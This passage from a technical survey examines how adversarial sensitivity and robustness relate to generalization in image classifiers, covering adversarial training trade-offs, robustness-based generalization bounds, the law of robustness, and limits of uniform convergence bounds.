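To separate these cases, Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold they knew. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with random shifts, shears, sizes and rotations. A differentiable program turns these settings into an image. For an ordinary attack, they changed each pixel by up to 0.3. For an *on-manifold* attack, they instead changed each setting by up to 0.3 and searched for a combination that the classifier got wrong. The altered image is still a valid letter of the same class.

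Real images don't come with such a program. For EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (faces), the researchers trained a generative model for each class. The model's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the attack changes those numbers, and the decoder turns the result back into an image. Using a separate model for each class is meant to preserve the true class, though the decoded images are not always realistic.

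On FONTS, the closest valid image to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the original, so the perturbation had left the manifold of valid images at nearly a right angle. On-manifold adversarial examples also existed but were much harder to find, and they changed visible features, such as the tail of a handwritten 8.

Stutz and colleagues then trained the same network on training sets of 250 to 40,000 images. As the test error fell, so did the success rate of on-manifold attacks, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Differences can be missed when comparing success rates if the attack nearly always works, but on CelebA the average size of the perturbation supported the same conclusion.

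They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization. The experiments support a close relationship, but the two are defined differently. Test error is measured on randomly drawn inputs, whereas an on-manifold attack searches for the worst input nearby. A classifier could make very few mistakes on the manifold and still have one near almost every input, a possibility Gilmer and colleagues had explored with data on two spheres.

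Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also lowered the test error, especially with few FONTS training images. The benefit disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate, but returned when the researchers instead searched for the worst shift, shear, scaling and rotation of each image. Searching worked better than choosing these transformations at random. Reducing worst-case sensitivity can therefore reduce the clean generalization gap if the perturbations resemble the variation in real data.

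### The accuracy cost of adversarial training

The usual way to lower adversarial sensitivity is *adversarial training*. At each step, an attack looks for the perturbation δ of each training image that raises the loss most, within a size limit ε, and the weights then change to reduce that loss:

minimize over the weights w: (1/m) Σᵢ max L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; w), yᵢ), with each δᵢ no larger than ε.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) compared adversarial training with standard training on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*. The *clean gap* in the table is the generalization gap on unaltered images, and the *robust gap* is the generalization gap in robust error.

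| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, training set | 100% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy, test set | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Clean gap | 4.8 points | 12.7 points |
| Robust accuracy, training set | not reported | 100% |
| Robust accuracy, test set | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Robust gap | not reported | 54.2 points |

Adversarial training made the network far less sensitive but more than doubled its generalization gap on clean data. If adversarial sensitivity were a symptom of overfitting, we would expect the gap to shrink as sensitivity fell.

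However, adversarial training does not always widen the clean gap. Sanyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 against L2 perturbations of size 0, 0.25 and 1. As the perturbation size increased, clean test accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.8% and then 81.6%, while training accuracy fell from almost 100% to 97.2% and then 86.0%. The gap stayed between 4.4 and 4.8 points. Test accuracy fell because the networks no longer fitted all the training images.

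Many of the images that the adversarially trained networks failed to fit were unusual. A training algorithm can't easily distinguish a rare kind of cat from a labelling error, and adversarial training tends to leave both unfitted. Failing to fit labelling errors does no harm, but failing to fit rare cats can lower test accuracy, because the test set contains them too. In another experiment, Sanyal and colleagues put random labels on 15% of MNIST, about 9,000 training images. An adversarially trained network made 997 training errors, 994 of them on those images. It must still have fitted most of the random labels, so adversarial training only partly prevents memorization.

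*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable when a classifier is made robust. In the paper's model, an input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and d weak features, each with a mean of η times the label and a variance of 1. If η = 3/√d, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them gives the right label more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so an adversary who shifts each of them by 0.06 toward the other class gives them exactly that class's distribution.

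In 5% of inputs from class B, the strong feature points to class A and the weak ones to B. A classifier with 99% accuracy on both classes must label at least four fifths of these inputs B, or it would get more than 1% of class B wrong. But the adversary can turn most A inputs into inputs of this kind, which the classifier will usually label B too, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has clean and robust accuracy of 95%.

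Some evidence suggests that real images contain predictive but fragile features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes two training sets in which the labels match adversarial perturbations in the images but look wrong to a person. Networks trained on these sets correctly classified 44% and 55% of the ordinary images in CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, compared with about 10% for guessing.

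Stutz and colleagues object that the adversary in the model of Tsipras and colleagues changes the true class, since an altered A input is more likely to be a B. People can still recognize what a photograph shows after imperceptible changes, so a robust and accurate classifier should exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use features that people ignore. The conflict between robustness and accuracy in their model would remain with unlimited data, when training error and true error are the same, so it can explain lower accuracy but not the wider clean gap in the table.

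Raghunathan and colleagues examine whether limited data explains why robust training can generalize worse than standard training. In their example, the true function is a staircase, and nearly all inputs lie at the middle of a step. Standard training on a few points fits a straight line, which is nearly right at the middle of each step. Robust training must keep the prediction constant around each training point, so it fits a more complicated curve that does badly where there is no data. With enough data, robust training recovers the staircase and does better than standard training.

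Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding a correctly labeled example can raise the error of linear regression. In one example, the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that fit this input are (0, 0, 1), so the first weight is wrong by 1. If the input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct value of 1, the solution becomes (½, ½, 1), and the first two weights are each wrong by ½. When the input coordinates are independent with mean zero, and the first two have variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

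If limited data causes the higher clean test error of adversarial training, the difference from standard training should shrink as the training set grows. It did on CIFAR-10 in the 2019 experiments. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier seen the opposite trend, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training helped with few examples and hurt with many. Raghunathan and colleagues found no such harm on MNIST and attribute the disagreement to how the networks were initialized.

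Either trend is possible in theory. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves for two simple data models that more data can widen the difference in clean error before it starts to narrow. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that the outcome depends on the strength of the adversary's perturbations. The difference eventually vanishes when they are weak, but it remains even with unlimited data when they are strong enough to change the true class.

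The extra data do not need human labels. In *robust self-training*, a network trained in the standard way labels new images, and a second network then trains adversarially on both the original and the new images. With 500,000 unlabelled images, Raghunathan and colleagues raised clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Clean accuracy was still lower than with standard self-training on the same images, which reached 96.4%.

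Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, tested another popular explanation, that adversarial training bends the decision boundary around every training point, making it jagged and dependent on which points are in the training set. If so, the variance between models trained on different training sets should keep rising as the training perturbations get larger.

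It did so in a two-dimensional example. But on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the variance rose and then fell, peaking near the perturbation size at which the network could no longer fit all the perturbed training images. The bias kept rising and made up most of the clean error, even where the training error was zero, so networks trained on different samples tended to make the same mistakes.

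This result makes the jagged boundary an unlikely main cause. It fits better with the linear example, where the error comes from a systematic preference for small weights. It also suggests that remedies that reduce bias can help most. Adversarial pre-training mainly reduced bias, and unlabelled data reduced both bias and variance, while stopping early and widening the network mainly reduced variance.

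In 2025, robust models were still less accurate than standard ones on clean images. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports a clean CIFAR-10 accuracy of 90.0% for a standard ResNet-50 and of 86.1%, 78.7% and 71.3% for three robust versions. *Generalist++* (2025) presents a training method designed to reduce this trade-off. The method reached a clean accuracy of 88.1%, compared with 87.3% for ordinary adversarial training of the same network, and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding collection of attacks, from 46.1% to 53.3%.

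### The robust generalization gap

Robust accuracy can fail to carry over to new images even when clean accuracy does. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning one that is accurate on clean data. The data in their proof form two clusters in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate of an example has a standard deviation σ on the order of d^(1/4).

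A simple classifier averages n training examples, after flipping the sign of those from the second class, and uses the result as its weights. A rough calculation shows how many it needs:

- The true class contributes about d to the score of a fresh example. If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), even a single training example gives a clean error below 1%.
- Averaging leaves noise of about σ/√n in each weight. An adversary who changes every coordinate by ε can exploit all d of these errors at once and shift the score by about εdσ/√n.
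- This shift stays below d only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is on the order of ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learning algorithm with fewer examples, up to a logarithmic factor, has an expected robust error of almost 50%. For perturbations of a fixed size, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning.

The result depends on the data distribution. When every coordinate is +1 or −1, a classifier can remove small perturbations by rounding each coordinate to the nearer value, and then it doesn't need the extra data. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adversarial training on them gave around 90% robust test accuracy with a small robust gap. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues got 47% robust test accuracy and a robust gap of about 50 points.

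Training for longer can widen the robust gap. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that overfitting greatly reduced robust test performance on four image datasets, including ImageNet. Stopping training early matched the gains of almost all the more recent adversarial training algorithms. Standard networks usually tolerate long training, so this overfitting may barely show on an ordinary test set.

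In the largest comparison, *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with different architectures, training methods and other settings. The robust gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. For each of many measures, they computed the Kendall rank correlation with the robust gap, which is the share of network pairs that the measure and the gap rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite order.

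| Measure, computed on the training set | Rank correlation with the robust gap |
|---|---|
| Margin in class probability, on perturbed images | 0.79 |
| Average loss on perturbed images | −0.78 |
| Difference between outputs for clean and perturbed images | −0.45 |
| Size of the input gradient, on clean images | −0.42 |

Networks that responded less to perturbations of their training images tended to have larger robust gaps. Novak and colleagues found the opposite for the clean gap, which tended to be larger in networks with larger Jacobian norms. The reason is probably that a network has to be robust on its training images before it can lose robustness on new ones. For example, a network that the attack fools on every training image has a robust gap of zero.

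Among networks with a similar loss on perturbed training images, the input gradient still had a correlation of −0.35 with the robust gap, so differences in fit do not fully explain this correlation. Kim and colleagues consider the input gradient the most robust indicator of the gap, but they note that the correlations of all the measures varied widely with the training settings and that none estimated the gap perfectly. The networks with the highest robust test accuracy had an intermediate loss on perturbed training images, between about 0.5 and 1. Networks with a lower loss were more robust on their training images but less robust on new ones.

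## When low sensitivity guarantees a small gap

Some theorems guarantee a small generalization gap when sensitivity is low, although in the experiments with adversarial training the less sensitive network often had the larger gap. These theorems assume that the classifier's behavior changes little across whole regions of input space and that those regions contain enough training examples.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

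Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the set of all labelled inputs into K cells before drawing the training set. They call a training algorithm (K, ε)-robust if the loss of the classifier it produces differs by at most ε between any training example and any other point in the same cell. If M is the largest possible loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|true loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M√( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / m ).

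If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, M is 1 and the left-hand side is the size of the generalization gap.

The proof first bounds how far the shares of training examples in the cells deviate from their expected values. Let μᵢ be the probability that a fresh example lands in cell i, and Nᵢ the number of training examples there. The sum of the deviations, Σ|Nᵢ/m − μᵢ|, is twice the largest amount by which any group of cells exceeds its expected share. For a given group, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an excess of λ/2 or more by e^(−mλ²/2). K cells form 2^K groups, so by the union bound the probability that the sum reaches λ is at most 2^K·e^(−mλ²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root in the theorem.

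The true loss is the sum over all cells of μᵢ times the average loss in cell i. Replacing each μᵢ with Nᵢ/m, the fraction of training examples in cell i, changes this sum by at most Mλ. The average loss in a cell is within ε of the loss on every training example there, so the new sum is within ε of the training loss. The true loss and the training loss therefore differ by at most ε + Mλ.

The union bound in this proof is over groups of cells rather than classifiers, so the number of weights does not matter. However, the classifier must meet a strict condition. If the loss counts mistakes, a single adversarial example in the cell of a correctly classified training example raises ε from 0 to 1. Xu and Mannor relax the condition by letting some training examples violate it and adding the fraction that do to the bound. If 6,000 of 60,000 examples violate it, the bound rises by 0.1. This helps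 little with standard image networks, which have adversarial examples close to almost every image.

However, the proof never uses inputs that the data distribution cannot produce. If the cells contain only realistic inputs, adversarial examples off the data manifold do not affect ε. This agrees with Stutz and colleagues' finding that test error tracked the success of on-manifold attacks but not of ordinary ones.

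### The number of cells

Suppose there are 60,000 training examples and two classes, and we cut each input axis in half. With d dimensions, this makes 2^d boxes for each class, or 2^(d+1) cells in total. The table gives the second term of the bound for M = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Input dimensions | Cells | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 0.22 |
| 14 | 32,768 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 65,536 | 1.23 |
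| 784 | about 2 × 10^236 | about 7 × 10^115 |

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so for MNIST the bound is vacuous even if ε is zero. The cells are also so coarse that two images can share a cell even when every pixel differs by nearly half the brightness scale, and a classifier is unlikely to treat all such images alike. Smaller cells would lower ε but raise K.

Low-dimensional data could make the bound useful, because the cells only need to cover the data manifold. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, cite two estimates that put the dimension of MNIST slightly above 10. If the dimension were 12 and we could halve the manifold along each dimension, the second term would be about 0.44 for two classes. Cutting each dimension into quarters would create 34 million cells and raise the term to 28, so even a 12-dimensional manifold allows only a coarse division.

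Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, found a way to benefit from concentrated data without knowing the manifold. Let T be the number of cells that contain at least one training example. They proved that, with M now the largest loss of the trained classifier, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most

ε + M( (√2 + 1)√(T ln(2K/δ)/m) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/m ).

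Empty cells now matter only through ln K. If the cell probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, fall off exponentially or in a similar way, T grows only like a power of ln m, however large K is.

This is a big improvement, but the logarithm is still large in high dimensions. For the 784 halved axes, ln(2K/δ) is about 548, so with 60,000 examples the bound drops below 1 only if the data occupy at most 11 cells. Handwritten digits occupy far more, since two images fall into different cells whenever any pixel is bright in one and dark in the other. Kawaguchi and colleagues report that T is far smaller than K in many natural settings, but the bound is useful only if T is small compared with m/ln K.

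### Margins and Jacobian norms

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) replaces ε with a condition on the input margin. If every training example has an input margin greater than γ, we can cover the inputs with balls of radius γ/2 and make a separate copy of each ball for every class. Two points in the same ball are at most γ apart, so the classifier classifies any point the same way as a training example in its ball. This makes ε zero, and K is the number of classes times the number of balls.

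On a well-behaved manifold of dimension k, about (C/ρ)^k balls of radius ρ are enough, where C depends on the manifold's size and shape. For a fixed number of classes, the bound on the gap then grows in proportion to

√( (2C/γ)^k / m ).

The number of pixels no longer appears in the bound, but the dimension k is in the exponent. With k = 10, halving the margin γ requires 1,024 times as many examples for the same guarantee. For two classes and 60,000 examples, the bound falls below 1 only if γ is at least about 0.74C. A single ball of radius C would cover the whole manifold, so no realistic classifier has margins that large.

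Margins are hard to compute, so Sokolić and colleagues bound them from below with the Jacobian. They use its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If this norm is at most s everywhere near a training example, moving the input by a distance r moves the list of class probabilities by at most s·r. For the true class to tie with another, the list has to move by at least the output margin divided by √2. So

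input margin ≥ output margin / (√2·s).

If the true class has a probability of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.1, and s is 2, the input margin is at least 0.28.

The guarantee requires a limit on the slope all around every training example, so the Jacobian norm that Novak and colleagues correlated with the gap can't replace s. That norm is never smaller than the spectral norm at the same point, but they averaged it over individual test images, and a low average does not rule out a steep slope a short distance from those images.

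One such limit is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. It does not grow with depth if each matrix has orthonormal rows (perpendicular and of length 1). An earlier bound that Sokolić and colleagues discuss doubles with every added layer, even when the product of the weight norms stays fixed. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) instead uses derivatives with respect to the weights. For regression on manifold data, its bound also depends on the manifold's dimension.

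### Averaging over training runs

Training is usually random, because the initial weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run. *Ensemble Robustness and Generalization of Stochastic Deep Learning Algorithms* (Zahavy, Kang and colleagues, 2016) therefore takes the largest change in loss within each training example's cell and averages it over runs. If this average is at most ε̄ for every training example, the expected size of the gap is at most ε̄ plus the same square-root term as before.

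Suppose each run produces a network that is fragile around a different 10% of the training examples. Each network then has ε = 1, but ε̄ is only 0.1. Xu and Mannor's relaxed condition would also add only 0.1 here, so averaging over runs isn't the only way to get this improvement. Averaging doesn't help if every run is fragile around the same examples, which is common, since adversarial perturbations made for one network often fool others.

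Zahavy and colleagues also present a theorem whose bound omits the number of cells. It cannot be right as stated. There are finitely many possible digital images, so every possible labelled image could have its own cell. Then ε̄ would be zero for any algorithm, and with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the theorem would limit the gap to 0.03. But the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had gaps of about 0.9.

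In experiments on MNIST, Zahavy and colleagues perturbed the training images to raise the loss and recorded the largest change in loss for each network. They compared this measure with test error across networks with different widths and learning rates. For ordinary training, the correlation was 0.84 for single networks and 0.86 after averaging over five runs. For Bayes-by-backprop, a method that learns a probability distribution over the weights, averaging raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.74. These correlations do not test the bound, which would be vacuous for images of 784 pixels.

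### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke approached the relationship from the other direction, asking how sensitive a function must be if it fits noisy labels. They measure sensitivity with the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is its steepest slope anywhere. If f(x) is 1 and the predicted class is the sign of f, an adversary has to move the input x by at least 1/L to change the class.

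Their *law of robustness* concerns functions with p adjustable weights that try to match m labels between −1 and 1 on inputs with d dimensions. It has four main assumptions:

- The weights are not astronomically large, and a small change to them changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, or come from a mixture of a few distributions that do. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Examples are a suitably scaled Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a sphere.
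- The labels are noisy, so that even the best possible prediction has a mean squared error of σ² > 0.
- The function fits the training labels better than that, with a mean squared error of at most σ² − τ.

With high probability, every such function then has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

(τ/σ)·√(md/p),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, a function with 50,000 weights would need a constant of around √3,072, or 55. Keeping the constant near 1 would take about md weights, or 154 million.

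The proof is simplest when the labels are coin tosses between −1 and 1 and the function fits them all exactly. By isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost always close to its mean. The mean cannot be close to both 1 and −1, so there is at least one of these values that the function takes with a probability of only about e^(−d/L²). To fit the data, the function must take that value on about half the examples, which has a probability of roughly e^(−md/L²), again ignoring constants. By the union bound, the chance that any of N such functions fits is at most N·e^(−md/L²). For functions with p weights, it is enough to check a grid of N weight settings, where ln N equals p up to a logarithmic factor. A fit is therefore unlikely unless L is at least about √(md/p).

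Fitting noisy labels this closely forces a generalization gap, as interpolating them does, and here the gap is at least τ in squared error. A model with few weights must also have a large Lipschitz constant. With enough weights the constant can be small, but the gap is still at least τ.

A function can have large slopes and still have low average-case sensitivity. Bubeck and Sellke note that it can fit the labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small, because the steep parts can occupy very little of the input space.

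They also compare the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law suggests between 1 million and 10 million weights if the effective dimension is between 15 and 150. They call the comparison highly speculative because the experiments measured robust test accuracy, not the Lipschitz constant.

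The same reasoning gives a uniform convergence bound that tightens as sensitivity falls. For a finite set H of functions with Lipschitz constant L, the main term is of order L√(ln|H|/(md)), compared with √(ln|H|/m) for the general bound. If L is 1 and d is 3,072, that term is about 55 times smaller. The result requires isoperimetry. It also requires a loss that changes gradually, so it does not apply directly to the fraction of mistakes.

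### Extensions and robust generalization

The assumption about the inputs is the hardest to check for real images. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it, along with the dependence on the number of weights, but its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only like m^(1/d), which is 1.01 for 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions.

Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, extended the law to inputs with heavier tails, more varied mixtures, functions with several outputs, and examples that depend on each other. He also gives explicit constants, which he did not try to optimize. For Gaussian inputs and perfectly fitted coin-toss labels, with 50,000 examples, 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 weights, the resulting lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.06. Two such inputs are typically about 1.4 apart, so fitting labels of 1 and −1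 to them requires a constant of about 1.4. The law therefore describes how sensitivity scales with size, but these constants give no useful number for a dataset like CIFAR-10.

Peter describes a related result for classifiers, which von Berg and colleagues proved in 2026. If a classifier fits m examples and comes from a finite set whose size has logarithm p ≥ m, the expected distance from an input to its decision boundary is at most on the order of p/(m√d). Peter also points out that many weights may not be enough for robustness, since the functions in one family of models remained fragile however many weights they had.

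Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalization, and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made a connection for squared error. Let an adversary move each input by up to ρ. A function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most Lρ, so its robust training error is at most (√(σ² − τ) + Lρ)². Its robust true error is at least σ², because an adversary can't reduce the error. The robust gap is therefore at least

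σ² − (√(σ² − τ) + Lρ)².

If σ² is 0.25 and τ is 0.09, the formula guarantees a robust gap of at least 0.09 when Lρ is zero and at least about 0.05 when Lρ is 0.05, but it guarantees no gap once Lρ reaches 0.1. A smooth function that fits noise is thus robust on its training examples but not on new ones. The networks that Kim and colleagues compared showed a similar pattern, although they were classifiers and the formula concerns squared error.

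More and colleagues then used the robust gap to derive two new lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The first covers all bounded functions with a given Lipschitz constant and is again of order m^(1/d). The second covers only functions with a small robust error and also depends on ρ. The second bound requires τ to exceed a multiple of m^(−1/d). Since m^(−1/d) is 0.99 for 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, the bound is informative only for low-dimensional data. They did not run experiments.

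### Sufficient but not necessary

A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee a small gap when there are few training examples relative to the dimension of the data, as a construction adapted from Bubeck and Sellke shows. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere of radius 1 are almost certainly at least 1 apart. A function can therefore have a separate bump at each training point, equal to the label there and falling to zero within a distance of ½. This function fits any labels, has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and has the correct sign everywhere less than ½ from a training point. If the labels are coin tosses, its generalization gap is still 50 percentage points.

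The robustness bound accounts for this through K. Making ε zero would require cells so small and numerous that almost all of them would contain no training example, and the theorem does not limit the classifier's errors in those empty cells. Low sensitivity therefore guarantees a small gap only if most of the cells where new examples will fall also contain training examples.

A small gap does not guarantee low sensitivity, even with plenty of data. Frei and colleagues' two-layer networks had a gap close to zero, but a small perturbation could flip their prediction on nearly every input. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) also notes that a model that generalizes well may not come from a robust algorithm.

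Xu and Mannor proved that a property they call *weak robustness* is necessary and sufficient for generalization as the training set grows. It requires only that, for nearly every fresh dataset of the same size, the average loss is not noticeably higher than the training loss. This property does not involve neighbourhoods of the training examples, so a classifier can satisfy it with an adversarial example next to every input, provided fresh datasets rarely contain such examples.

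## How a well-generalizing linear classifier defeats uniform convergence

Under Xu and Mannor's weak robustness, a classifier may fail completely on some datasets, as long as fresh data rarely resemble them. Uniform convergence bounds allow far fewer such exceptions. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear classifier whose generalization gap is close to zero, although even the tightest uniform convergence bound for it is close to 1. They started with an experiment on how existing bounds for neural networks change as the training set grows.

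### Bounds that rise with more data

The networks in this experiment had five fully connected layers, each 1,024 units wide, and were trained to classify MNIST digits, one image at a time. Training stopped once 99% of the training images had an output margin of at least 10, so networks trained on different numbers of images fit their data about equally well. The test error fell roughly in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training images, so 16 times as many images cut it by about 70%. Two well-known bounds on the generalization gap grew at least as fast as m^0.68, so the same increase in data made them more than six times as large.

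The bounds come from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, and Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the second bound limits the true error to

(share of training examples with an output margin of at most γ) + (Bℓ√h / (γ√m)) · P · R.

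The symbols have the following meanings:

- B is the largest length of any input, ℓ is the number of layers and h is their width.
- γ is an output margin that one can choose. Nagarajan and Kolter set it to 10, which keeps the first term at or below 0.01.
- P is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_ℓ‖.
- R measures how far training has moved the weights. If Zₖ is the initial value of Wₖ, then R = √( Σₖ ‖Wₖ − Zₖ‖_F² / ‖Wₖ‖² ), where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

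The bound of Bartlett and colleagues also contains P/γ, but it replaces ℓ√h·R with a sum of each unit's weight change. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of this bound is tighter than theirs. They measured the weights' distance from zero, and Nagarajan and Kolter changed this to the distance from initialization, which grows less with width.

P limits the slope of the logits, as in the margin bounds of Sokolić and colleagues, so when P/γ is large, the weights guarantee only a small input margin.

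To see how P enters the bound, suppose we add noise Uₖ to each weight matrix Wₖ. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that if each ‖Uₖ‖ is at most ‖Wₖ‖/ℓ, the output changes by at most

e · B · P · Σₖ ‖Uₖ‖/‖Wₖ‖.

They chose the noise so that this change usually stays below γ/4, which is too small to turn a prediction with margin γ into a mistake. The weights then need to be specified only to about the precision that the noise allows. As with finite sets of classifiers, a shorter description gives a smaller bound. A large P allows very little noise, so the description is long and the bound is large.

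When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, P was closely correlated with the generalization gap. P kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the output margins removed this growth.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's networks, P grew about in proportion to the number of training images, m, and the distance from initialization grew at least as fast as m^0.4. The formula divides by only √m, so the growth of P alone makes the bound rise like √m. Bounds based on the number of weights do not grow with m. For these networks, one of them is of order ℓh/√m, which falls as data are added but is still vacuous at about 21 for 60,000 images.

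P can also greatly overstate how much a network stretches real inputs. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) examined an 11-layer network trained on 4,096 MNIST images. The spectral norms gave an upper bound of about 10,000 on the length of the tenth layer's output, at least 100 times the observed length.

How the bounds change with m depends on the network and the training settings. The table gives the approximate exponent of m for the test error and the bounds, so a positive exponent means the quantity grows with m.

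| Setting | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, width 1,024, batch size 1 | −0.43 | 0.68 |
| Same networks, with γ set to the median output margin | −0.43 | 0.48 |
| Width 128 | not reported | 0.94 |
| Width 2,000 | not reported | 0.79 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| Five layers, batch size 32 | −0.44 | −0.23 |

With batches of 32 images the bounds do fall, though only about half as fast on this scale as the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that larger batches help because they make the weight updates less noisy. But the bounds also rank batch sizes in the wrong order. With 16,384 training images, switching from small to large batches lowered the bounds about a hundredfold but slightly raised the test error.

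The distance from initialization and P still grew at least as fast as m^0.3 with a squared loss, which can reach its minimum at finite weights. The growth was therefore not just a side effect of when training stopped under the cross-entropy loss, which pushes weights towards infinity. A poor choice of reference point does not explain the growth either, because the trained networks did not stay close to each other. The distance between networks trained on two different samples also grew with m, as did the distance between networks trained on the same images in a different order.

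A third possibility is what Nagarajan and Kolter call pseudo-overfitting, in which a network raises its scores sharply around each training image without moving the decision boundary. Its training margins would then be much larger than its test margins, and any margin-based bound would have to be large even though the classifier made few mistakes. But they found that the difference between average training and test margins shrank like m^(−0.33) and was much smaller than 10 for large training sets, so pseudo-overfitting was too weak to explain the size of the bounds.

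These measurements count against particular bounds, but a better description of the networks that training produces might still lead to a useful bound. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore asked how good a bound the best possible description could give.

### The tightest algorithm-dependent bound

If we fix the initial weights, the order of the examples and everything else random about training except the data, each dataset T of m examples leads to exactly one classifier, h_T. We can picture a table with a row for every possible training set T and a column for every dataset S on which we might measure errors. The cell in row T and column S contains the absolute difference between the true error of h_T and its error on S.

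The generalization gap concerns only the diagonal of the table, where S and T are the same dataset. A uniform convergence bound must also cover the other cells. We can first remove the rows and columns of some unlucky datasets, as long as the total probability of those datasets is at most δ. The bound is the largest value that remains.

In symbols, let A be a collection of allowed datasets with a total probability of at least 1 − δ. The *tightest algorithm-dependent bound* is the smallest ε for which some choice of A satisfies

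|true error of h_T − error of h_T on S| ≤ ε for all S and T in A.

No uniform convergence bound that covers the trained classifiers can be smaller. If the bound left out more classifiers, the probability that the algorithm returns one it does not cover would exceed δ.

The difficulty comes from having to exclude the same datasets for all classifiers. The algorithm picks its classifier after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every classifier on the same dataset. If each classifier could have its own exceptions, the worst datasets for a classifier with a true error of 1% would be easy to exclude, because it gets 1,000 fresh examples all wrong with a probability of only 10^(−2,000).

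An artificial example from Nagarajan and Kolter shows how harmful this can be. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and a fixed rule determines their true classes. The algorithm has this rule built in and returns a classifier that follows it except at the exact negative of every training input, where it gives the wrong answer. If the training set contains (0.3, −1.2), for instance, the classifier errs at (−0.3, 1.2).

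A fresh example has zero probability of being one of these m points, so the true error is zero. The training error is also zero, and so is the gap. Let T′ contain the negatives of all the inputs in T, each with its true class. T′ looks like a fresh sample, but the classifier h_T gets every example in it wrong. We call a dataset built from the training set in this way a *bad dataset*. The cell in row T and column T′ therefore contains a 1.

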